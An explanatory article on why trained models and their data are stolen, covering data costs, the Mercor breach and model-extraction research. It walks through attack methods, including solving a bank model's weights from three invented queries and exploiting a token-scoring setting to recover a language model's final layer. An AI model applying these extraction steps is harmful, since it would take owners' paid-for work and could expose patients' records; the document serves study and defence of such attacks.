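# Why models trained on costly or sensitive data are stolen, and how the data and the weights are protected

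## What is in a trained model that someone would steal?

Model theft is copying a trained machine-learning model, or the data behind it, without the owner's permission. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules a programmer wrote. The owner may be a hospital with one model that reads X-rays, a bank that scores loan applications, or a developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Gathering the examples can cost a great deal, some of them may be confidential, and training can take a lot of computing. Training produces a file, and anyone who copies it has much of what the owner paid for.

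### How data turns into weights

Most current models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple, interconnected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, which the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design (its architecture) can run the model on suitable hardware.

Suppose that a hospital wants a model to find fractures in X-rays. It gathers images, and its radiologists mark each one "fracture" or "no fracture". Such a mark is a label. Training usually starts from random weights. The program takes a small batch of images, computes a probability of fracture for each, and compares the results with the labels. The size of the error is a number called the loss. For one image it is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label: a model that put 0.99 on the right answer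 has a loss of about 0.01, and one that put 0.1 on it has a loss of about 2.3. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning governance, write the step as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss on the batch and $\eta$ for the size of the step. After many such steps the layers have specialised. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, the early layers of an image model may detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into objects.

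Once trained, the model can be used without the X-rays. Its weights encode an approximation of the radiologists' judgement, and they may also contain traces of some individual images, which researchers call memorisation.

Large language models go through several stages of training, each on different data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text from web pages, books and articles. This text needs no labels, because the next token is itself the right answer. Fine-tuning then uses thousands to millions of labelled examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training shifts the weights towards those that score well. The scores often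 come from a reward model, a separate model that developers train on people's rankings of different responses.

In practice developers mix these ingredients. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Arcee trained its language model Trinity Large on both prompts written by people and instructions generated by stronger "teacher" models. Arcee also recorded whole coding sessions, including edits and test results, so that the model would learn the process of editing and testing as well as the finished code. For reinforcement learning, it preferred tasks with an objective check and used a reward model for the rest. A simulated task with a scoring rule, built for a model to practise on, is called a *reinforcement-learning environment*, and it is part of the training material along with the text.

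The rounds of training differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training, 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion, less than 1% of the total, in everything after that. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this late training, and from extra computing when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. A thief may therefore care most about the small amount of data used in late training, which tends to be the part that took expert labour to make.

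A *reasoning trace*, one kind of late-stage training data, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the researchers found that their base model did not reliably separate its reasoning from its answer. Before starting reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on examples with both in their proper places. Traces from one model can therefore be used to train another, which makes them worth copying.

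### Proprietary data and sensitive data

Owners keep data private for two reasons. Data is *proprietary* if it is valuable because others lack it, and *sensitive* if disclosing it would harm someone. A manufacturer's records of how its turbines wear out are proprietary, but no person would be harmed if they leaked. Old complaints with customers' names in them are sensitive even if no competitor would pay for them.

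The hospital's X-rays are both costly and sensitive. Competitors lack the radiologists' marks and would have to pay specialists to make new ones, and the images are part of patients' confidential records. A rival firm that copies the model's ability to find fractures takes money from the hospital without harming the patients, but someone who works out from the model whose records it was trained on exposes the patients. *AI Product Security* (2023), a primer for developers, gives the example of an attacker who queries a model trained on medical records to infer whether a particular person's data was in the training set. This is called *membership inference*. If every record in the set comes from patients with one disease, correctly inferring that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

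A model can also be worth stealing when its training data is neither proprietary nor sensitive. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) gives the example of algorithmic trading, where the market data is public and the value lies in the algorithm a firm has built on it.

### What the thief is after

Most obviously, a thief would want the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), describes the weights as combining computing, training data and improvements in method. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture and the hardware to run the model, and avoids having to train it again. The gap in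 cost between rebuilding a model and running a stolen one is probably wider for the largest models today, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Stealing the weights gives a thief the finished model, but not the knowledge of how its owner would build the next version. A later RAND report counts algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, among the most strategically valuable assets in the field. A thief would have to get those from source code, documents and the engineers themselves.

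A thief may also want the data behind the model, either to train a model of their own or for its confidential content. They can start from the dataset or from the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats data and models as linked assets, because a successful copy of a model can be the starting point for recovering the original's training data.

The remaining aim is to use a private copy of the model to prepare further attacks, which security researchers call reconnaissance. An attacker who can only submit transactions to a bank's fraud detector, for example, learns little from each attempt and leaves a record every time. With a copy, the attacker can calculate exactly how each detail of a transaction raises or lowers the fraud score, design one that the detector won't flag, and submit it once to the real system.

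Chandrasekaran and colleagues list similar motives for copying a model: data takes time and money to collect and label, training takes expensive computing, and knowledge of the model helps with a follow-up attack. In the first two cases, the thief wants the model's abilities without paying to develop them. They treat the exposure of training data separately, as a privacy risk, but for an owner of medical records it is also a motive for theft.

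### Three places of attack

A thief can target the stored dataset, the weights, or the interface through which customers use the model. *Dataset Inference* (2021), a paper on proving ownership, similarly distinguishes between thieves with access to the private training data, those with access to the model, and those who can only send queries.

The dataset is stored by its owner and often also by suppliers, such as the annotation firm, the data broker, or the cloud provider. RAND notes that developers of the largest models often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they do not have exclusive control of it. A hospital's archive, by contrast, may be the only copy.

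The weights are in storage and, while the model is running, in the machines' memory. An intruder or an insider can copy them from either. *Exfiltration* is the unauthorised transfer of weights or data out of a protected system. By 2024, according to RAND, a leading model had leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice.

The *query interface*, or API, is a service through which users send inputs to a model and receive outputs without holding the weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which a cloud provider charges by the query and reveals neither architecture nor weights. A thief can attack such a service without breaking in, by sending inputs, storing the answers and training a new model on the pairs. This technique is called *distillation*, which means training one model,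 the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make smaller models out of large ones, and it becomes unauthorised when the teacher's owner forbids it. *Model extraction* is the wider term for building a copy of a model, or recovering part of it, from its answers to queries.

The copier needs suitable inputs to query the model with, though, since holiday photographs will teach a student little about fractures. *In-distribution data* means inputs that resemble those the model was trained on and will receive in use, in this case X-rays of bones. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that access to such data matters more to the success of a copy than how cleverly the queries are chosen.

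| Place of attack | What the thief obtains | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dataset, or a supplier's copy | The examples and labels themselves, including anything confidential | Computing and skill to train a model |
| Stored or running weights | The full model, for private and unmonitored use | Hardware to run it; the dataset, apart from what the weights retain |
| Query interface | Answers to chosen inputs, from which to train an approximate copy | The original weights; often suitable inputs; computing for training |

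### A good copy and a faithful copy

Two copies of the same model can both deserve the name and still differ a great deal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated two goals that earlier work had tended to run together. Write $f(x)$ for the original's answer to input $x$, $g(x)$ for the copy's answer, and $y$ for the truth. Then

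- *accuracy* is the probability that $g(x) = y$, so it measures how well the copy does the task;
- *fidelity* is the probability that $g(x) = f(x)$, so it measures how closely the copy matches the original, errors included.

Copies with the same accuracy can differ in how often they agree with the original. Suppose the hospital's model is right on 90 of 100 X-rays and a copy is right on 92. If all eight of the copy's errors are among the original's ten, the two agree on 98 images. If none of them are, the two agree on only 82.

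Fidelity can also be high without any copying. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images from Instagram. They trained a copy on the classifier's answers to the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, a public collection. Measured on its five best guesses for each picture, the copy reached 94.3% accuracy and 96.2% fidelity. The same network trained on ImageNet's own labels, without the original's answers, reached 93.7% and 95.1%. Most of the agreement therefore arose because two competent models give the same answer to easy questions.

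There is a limit to how closely a copy trained on a model's answers can match the original. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly copied a model using the same data, a small public set of clothing images. The copies matched the original on about 93.4% of test images. Repeating the original's random starting point and the order of its training examples raised this only to 93.7%, because small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic still made the models diverge. The limit will differ for other models and tasks. The researchers also recovered the weights of a small two-layer network directly, by solving for them from very precise outputs, but that method relies on a structure far simpler than that of a modern language model.

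A thief who wants to sell a copied fracture detector needs it to be accurate and has no use for the original's mistakes. Someone preparing an attack on the original needs fidelity, meaning a copy that matches the original's outputs, mistakes included, because an input that fools such a copy is more likely to fool the original. Stealing the weights serves both purposes, because the thief then has the original model.

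### What each form of deployment puts in other hands

Much of this exposure depends on how the owner chooses to deliver the model. With a hosted interface, the weights stay on machines the owner controls, and outsiders receive only answers. The owner can log queries, limit their number and decide how much each answer reveals. For a classifier, Jagielski and colleagues list options ranging from the single most likely label, through confidence scores for some or all labels, to the raw numbers from which the model computes those scores. More detail generally makes copying easier. A language-model provider must similarly decide whether to show the reasoning trace.

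Some customers, commonly hospitals, will not send their data to an outside company. The vendor can instead install the model on the customer's own servers. This keeps the data on site, but it puts the weights on machines that the customer's administrators run, and the vendor can usually no longer see the queries.

When a model runs on a user's device, such as a phone, a camera or a portable scanner, strangers physically hold its weights, perhaps in thousands of copies. They can open the device and take measurements from it. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) covers attacks through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as power use, and finds that most side-channel attacks on embedded neural networks aim to extract the model. Jagielski and colleagues cite one case in which researchers recovered a network's weights by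 monitoring the power consumption of the microprocessor that ran it.

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall a model after its release, and RAND accordingly sees no value in securing particular copies of a published model. Owners decide separately whether to publish the dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) distinguishes open-weights releases, which supply the final model, from fully open ones, which also supply the training data and code. An owner who publishes only the weights may still have a confidential dataset to protect, and anyone who downloads the model can search it for traces of that data for as long as they like, without the owner seeing their queries.

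## What does training data cost, and is it stolen directly?

Developers of language models collected most of their training text for free from public websites. They now also pay specialists to write and grade material that the web does not contain. Rivals can collect the public text themselves, so a thief has far more reason to steal the specialists' work.

### If the writers had been paid

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, asked what developers would have spent if they had paid people to write their training text. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and valued each dataset at its replacement cost, meaning the cost of making an equally useful one from scratch. Most developers disclose how large a dataset is but not what it contains, so the researchers counted words and ignored quality. They assumed that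 a person writes 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This gives

$$\text{cost in dollars} = \frac{\text{number of words}}{30 \times 60} \times 3.85$$

or about $2.14 per thousand words. A novel of 70,000 words comes to $150, and a trillion words to about $2.1 billion.

The training costs come from existing estimates of hardware, energy and, for a few models, research salaries. By these estimates, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model studied. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train.

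Kandpal and Raffel chose their assumptions to keep the estimate low. Their formula gives the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* a value of $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing it, roughly 400 times as much. However, because the formula counts words, it gives a page of advertising the same value as a page of a medical textbook.

The bigger weakness, for judging the incentive to steal, is that no rival would have to pay the replacement cost. Kandpal and Raffel set out to estimate what developers owe to writers, not what it would cost someone else to get the text. By their method, writing the 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training text for Olmo 3 would cost about $9.5 billion, using the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens, yet the model's developers have published the data for anyone to download.

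### What developers pay for expert data

AI companies pay large sums for training data made to order. One of the largest sellers is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write tasks for AI models and grade the answers. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, accounted for about 91% of that revenue.

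Gross revenue is everything that customers pay, before Mercor pays its experts. 茄子 (2026) puts the contractors' share at about two thirds in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, an account of the same documents for a Chinese technology site. Their share would be about $410 million in six months, or about $2.3 million a day. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody said in October 2025 that the company paid industry experts up to $200 an hour, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Infomarine's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. That maximum is about 50 times the wage that Kandpal and Raffel assumed.

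Spending has kept rising since then. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. Estimates for the whole market are much rougher. Ali Ansari, the founder of Mercor's competitor Micro1, put the market at $10–15 billion in TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*, but he was promoting his own company.

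Some sellers charge by the record. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that unnamed people in the Chinese data trade quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in a piece of software. A full record of a task at work can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). Even the cheapest record costs as much as Kandpal and Raffel's novel, and ten thousand user records cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. Some of the people quoted may be selling data themselves, so actual prices could be lower. Still, these prices explain why an ordinary company's logs have become worth stealing. One founder told Huxiu that a friend at the developer DeepSeek had advised him to stop making products and sell his users' data instead, although his business was already profitable.

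Medical images have no comparable price list, but the cost of labelling them can be roughly estimated. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, mentions CheXpert, a collection of over 200,000 chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals, as an example of the data behind radiology models. If radiologists labelled that many images from scratch, at one minute per image and Mercor's top rate of $200 an hour, the work would take about 3,300 hours and cost about $670,000. It would cost $2 million if three radiologists read every image to catch each other's mistakes. The minute per image is only an assumption, and difficult scans take much longer. A developer of large language models could easily afford this, but many hospitals could not. A rival that could pay for new labels would still need the scans, which a hospital accumulates over years of treating patients.

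### How data compares with computing

Kandpal and Raffel's ratios compare computing that developers paid for with writing that they mostly did not pay for. The ratio is much smaller when it is based on what developers spend on data. Model makers paid Mercor about $560 million in six months, which was 91% of its revenue. The Information lists some newer companies among the top customers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even if those three had paid the whole $560 million, they would have averaged less than $190 million each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

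Expert data is therefore probably a substantial part of the cost of a leading model, but far less than ten times the cost of the computing. The comparison is rough because developers buy from several suppliers and use the same data for more than one model.

Good data also saves computing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites a study in which these attempts, called rollouts, took up more than 70% of the time spent on this stage of training. If the simulated task has bugs, or its scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, the developer wastes that time. A dataset that another developer has already used successfully is therefore worth more to a buyer or a thief than an untested one of the same size.

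### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services and that thousands of other companies also used. They had first compromised Trivy, an open-source program that scans code for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated code checks, and its maintainers believe the attackers got into LiteLLM that way, according to their statement in SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

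The hacking group TeamPCP then planted code in LiteLLM to collect login credentials from the systems that used it. The maintainers removed the code within hours of its discovery, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because victims install the harmful code themselves as part of a product they trust.

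On 30 March, an extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor soon confirmed a breach connected with LiteLLM and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. It was the first victim of the campaign to acknowledge it publicly, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security incidents. It is still unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the data. Security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the group's claims.

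It is also uncertain what the thieves took. The Next Web (2026) drew on court filings and the hackers' own claims for a breakdown of the 4 terabytes:

- 939 gigabytes of source code for Mercor's platform;
- a user database of 211 gigabytes;
- about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents.

The data taken in the Mercor breach may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. The items listed as stolen already add up to the full 4 terabytes, and none is a customer's training dataset. The code or the database might still contain tasks and scoring rules, which take up little space compared with video. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports said that the breach had also exposed customers' datasets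 and details of their secret projects. When Biometric Update published *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, Mercor had not confirmed the amount of data or whether it was genuine.

The seller allegedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive sale, which left them free to sell the same files to other buyers. Kannegieter compares this with Mercor's payments to its contractors, which exceeded $1.5 million a day. He argues that if the files covered a large share of Mercor's projects, the labour in them could have cost many times the asking price. The daily figure was several months old when the breach happened, and the accounts for early 2026 suggest that the actual figure was higher.

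But a low price is weak evidence that valuable training data was being sold cheaply. A seller who hopes for several buyers can ask less from each, and a buyer will pay less for files that nobody can verify. A price of one million dollars would also be unsurprising if the files were mostly interviews and identity documents.

Meta, a Mercor customer, paused its work with the company within days. It was reportedly worried that the breach had revealed how AI developers build their models. This information could be worth more to a competitor than the data itself, because the tasks a developer orders show which abilities it is trying to improve. Meta had not resumed the work by late July, according to 茄子.

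Mercor also faced at least seven class actions within two weeks, some over its handling of personal data, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. The company called the claims speculative and said it would contest them in court.

Kannegieter worried that thefts like this would discourage investment in specialist data, because companies that had not paid for it could use it anyway. So far there is little sign of that at Mercor. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew quickly in the months after the breach, and that by July it was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion. That was twice its valuation of the previous October. Perhaps customers had few alternatives, or had learned privately that their data was safe.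 The breach proves that attackers can get into a company that works for several leading developers at once, but there is no public evidence that a rival has trained a model on what they took.

### Buying similar data lawfully

A rival with money may not need to steal training data. ChinaTalk identified at least nine American companies that sell training data to Chinese AI developers. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), that figure covers a broad category of services, and no separate estimate exists for reinforcement-learning environments.

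One such environment might be a working imitation of PowerPoint, in which a model practises making slides. The seller builds the imitation and hires consultants or designers to write the rules for scoring the results. For programming tasks, it may instead buy a company's old code, including the bugs and the engineers' repairs, and test whether a model can find the same repairs. The seller spends most of the money before the first sale and almost nothing on each additional copy. The product also loses value as models improve, so the seller has good reason to sell it widely while it is new.

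Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know these work. An American developer can prevent this by paying for exclusive use, which may cost four or five times as much. Even then, the seller has learned which mistakes to avoid and will make a better product for the next customer. Contracts can limit what a supplier resells, but it is much harder for them to limit how it uses what it has learned.

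Mercor's sales to China caused a public dispute in early December 2026. Куликова, citing Forbes, reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which also sell training data, criticised Mercor for supplying Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

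Forbes had earlier put the Chinese share at 2% of revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Both numbers could be right if they cover different periods. Even a small share of Mercor's revenue can be a large purchase, since 1% of $3 billion a year is $30 million.

Both sides have money at stake. Micro1 would gain if American developers left Mercor, and Chouhan reports in *From selling his father's shoes on eBay at 12* that investors now value Micro1 at $4.1 billion. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

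Data sold openly may still belong to someone other than the seller. AI developers hire an industry's former workers as contractors partly because its companies refuse to share their data. These contractors may sell general skill, but they may also pass on a former employer's secrets. At least one of the lawsuits against Mercor alleges that the company trained customers' models on material that might belong to other companies.

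### When theft pays

For someone who wants the data for their own model, stealing it is the cheapest choice when

$$A + qF + L < \min(B, R)$$

where

- $A$ is the cost of the attack, or the price of files that someone else has stolen;
- $q$ is the chance of being caught and $F$ the penalty, so that $qF$ is the expected penalty;
- $L$ is the value lost because the stolen copy is worse, for example incomplete or out of date;
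- $B$ is the cost of building the same thing, and $R$ the price of a licence.

The same condition applies to a stolen model, where $L$ is the value lost if the copy performs worse than the original. A thief would also compare the cost of distillation with the other costs.

Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to build and $1 million to steal. The thief has a 10% chance of being caught and paying a $20 million penalty, which adds an expected cost of $2 million. The stolen copy lacks documentation and updates, which makes it worth $2.5 million less. Theft therefore costs $5.5 million in all. That is cheaper than building the dataset, which is the only lawful choice if nobody sells the data, but more expensive than buying a licence if the owner offers one for $4 million.

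Offering a licence also makes the owner less reliant on the law. Theft becomes the worse choice once the chance of being caught reaches 2.5%, compared with 32.5% when no licence is offered. Paying a supplier for exclusivity has the opposite effect, because rivals who can't buy the data have to either build their own or steal it.

Actual cases differ most in the cost of the attack and the price of a licence. The code in LiteLLM could reach thousands of companies, so attacking each one may have cost very little. For a hospital's confidential scans, there may be no licence at any price, and a rival without patients of its own cannot simply build a replacement. A licence would also not deter a thief who wants to use the records to expose or blackmail the patients.

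The condition also doesn't describe a group like Lapsus$, which had no model to train. Such a thief profits if ransom and sales bring in more than the cost of the attack plus the expected penalty. With the invented figures above, the thief would need to bring in more than 3 million dollars, which would take at least four buyers at the price allegedly asked for Mercor's files. Cheap licences would make buyers harder to find, but the victim might still pay a ransom to keep the files private.

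## Does copying a model through its answers save the thief the cost of the data?

Copying the simplest models through their answers saves the thief the whole cost of the data. The thief can send a few invented inputs to the query interface and solve equations for the weights, without ever seeing a training example. Large models have far too many weights for this, so the thief has to train a copy on the original's answers and needs realistic inputs to send. The saving then depends on whether the inputs or the answers were the expensive part of the data.

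### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is one of the simplest kinds of model in commercial use, and lenders have long scored loan applications with it. It multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)}}$$

Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone who receives $p$ can undo the conversion, because

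$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Each answer gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns (the $d$ weights and $b$), so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose that a bank's model has two inputs, an applicant's income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. A thief invents three applicants:

| Income $x_1$ | Debt $x_2$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
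|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0180 | −4 |

The first answer gives $b = -1$. The second gives $w_1 + b = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$, and the third gives $w_2 + b = -4$, so $w_2 = -3$. The thief can now score any applicant exactly as the bank does. For example, an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1 gets $2 \times 2 - 3 \times 1 - 1 = 0$, which is a probability of 50%. The bank may have needed the records of thousands of past loans to find those three numbers.

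The queries have to give independent equations. If none of the three invented applicants had any debt, the thief could not work out $w_2$ from the answers. If the bank rounded its answers to whole percentages, the thief's estimate of $w_2$ would be less accurate, at about −2.9. And if the bank returned only "approve" or "refuse", the thief would have to search for the inputs at which the decision changes, which takes many more queries. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on the machine-learning services of Amazon and a smaller company, BigML.

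A similar method works on small neural networks. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains how an attacker can exploit this. If the attacker changes the input gradually in one direction, the output changes at a steady rate until a unit switches on or off, and then the rate shifts. The size of the shift reveals the weights leading into that unit. Earlier researchers designed this method for exact arithmetic, and it failed with the rounded numbers that computers use. Jagielski's team made it tolerate the rounding and used it to recover their small two-layer network. Others have since extended the method to deeper networks, but Shafran and colleagues note that exact recovery takes far more queries than training an approximate copy.

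With a production language model, researchers have recovered one layer. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the last layer, which turns a list of internal numbers $h$ into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

For ada, one of OpenAI's smaller models at the time, $z$ contains about 50,000 scores, but $h$ turned out to contain only 1,024 numbers. Every possible list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 1,024 columns of $W$. The researchers collected the scores for many prompts and calculated how many independent patterns they needed to reproduce them all. The number stopped growing at 1,024, however many prompts they added. They also recovered $W$ from these patterns, apart from a choice of coordinates that cannot be determined from the answers.

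OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but a setting let customers raise the score of any token. By raising different tokens' scores in turn, the researchers could work out the full list. Recovering the layer cost them less than $20 for ada and for babbage, a slightly larger model. They also found the length of $h$ for the more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the setting with the returned probabilities. This makes the attack more expensive, but slower versions still work with only the most likely token.

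The stolen layer would save a thief almost nothing, because a model cannot run without its other layers. But it revealed the models' width, which OpenAI had kept secret.

### Training a copy on the answers

A thief who wants to copy a whole network usually uses distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. A rival clinic might run its own X-rays through the hospital's fracture detector and train a model on the results, instead of paying radiologists to mark the X-rays.

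Every query may cost money and makes the owner more likely to notice, so a thief will want to send as few as possible. Jagielski and Papernot describe two techniques for reducing the number. In active learning, the thief queries only the inputs on which the unfinished copy is least certain. Semi-supervised learning also trains the copy on inputs the thief never sends, because a network can learn what bones look like even from unlabelled X-rays. With enough unlabelled images, a thief needs answers for only a small fraction of them.

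These techniques reduce the number of labels the thief needs, but the thief still needs the images. Shafran and colleagues argue that earlier studies overlooked how much this matters. Researchers typically gave the attacker suitable inputs for free and counted the attack as a success if it took fewer queries than the original model had training examples.

To measure the effect, they gave an attacker a random part of the original model's training data, without the labels. The attacker sent these examples to the model and trained a copy on its answers. They ran the experiment on two standard tests, CIFAR-10 and MNLI. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cars and frogs. In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

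| Share of the training data | Accuracy of the copy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of the copy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Original model | 95.54% | 83.64% |

With a tenth of the photographs, the copy was 16 percentage points worse than the original, and with half of them it was still more than 3 points worse.

The researchers then trained the same network on the same examples with the true labels, without querying the original. This network did about as well as a copy trained on only the original's top label for each photograph. Training on the full list of probabilities improved the copy by about 4 percentage points when the attacker had few examples, and made no difference when it had many. Otherwise, the attacker got only what a person labelling the pictures could have provided. Shafran and colleagues therefore call the model a "labeling oracle".

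In the experiments, the attacker could try to make up for missing data by sending other inputs as queries until the total equalled the size of the original training set. An attacker that already had half the data gained at most 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on MNLI. One with little or no data gained more, but usually not enough for a good copy.

Two approaches did work well on CIFAR-10. One used photographs from CIFAR-100, a public collection with similar subjects. In the other, the attacker trained another network to generate pictures that the copy and the original would classify differently. This required no photographs, but it took 20 million queries, 400 times the number of pictures in the original training set. At an assumed price of a dollar per thousand queries, the answers would cost $20,000, while paying people three cents a picture to label all 50,000 training pictures would cost $1,500.

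The researchers also altered the original model to give plausible but false answers to inputs unlike its training data. This made the attacker's extra queries nearly useless on CIFAR-10, where the copy was sometimes worse than one trained without them. The effect was weaker on MNLI when the extra queries were close to ordinary sentences. Unrelated inputs had helped only because the original happened to respond to them much as it did to real ones.

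Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker often pays about as much as the owner did, and that researchers have exaggerated the threat. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to the attack, says a copy costs a fraction of the original but gives no figures. Shafran and colleagues are more convincing on photographs of cars and frogs, because anyone can label them for a few cents.

Their conclusion is weaker for labels that need an expert. Under the earlier assumptions, radiologists would charge about $670,000 to label 200,000 X-rays once each. Even at a dollar per query, labeling them with the hospital's model would cost $200,000, and a thief using semi-supervised learning would need far fewer answers. But this helps only someone who already has the scans, such as another hospital or a company that works with one.

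### When the answers are the expensive part

MNLI is a language task, but each of its answers is one of three labels. A thief saves more on each query to a chatbot, whose answer can be a finished program or several pages of worked reasoning that would take an expert hours to write.

DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce a training set for smaller models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by the independent research institute Epoch AI, puts this set at 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. Each example is therefore about 3,750 words, which would take a person just over two hours to write at the 30 words a minute that Kandpal and Raffel assumed. The table compares the cost of producing the set in different ways, assuming a price of $25 per million tokens for the model.

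| Who writes the answers | Cost of one example | Cost of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A person on Kandpal and Raffel's $3.85 an hour | $8 | $6.4 million |
| An expert on Mercor's top rate of $200 an hour | $417 | $333 million |
| A language model | $0.13 | $100,000 |

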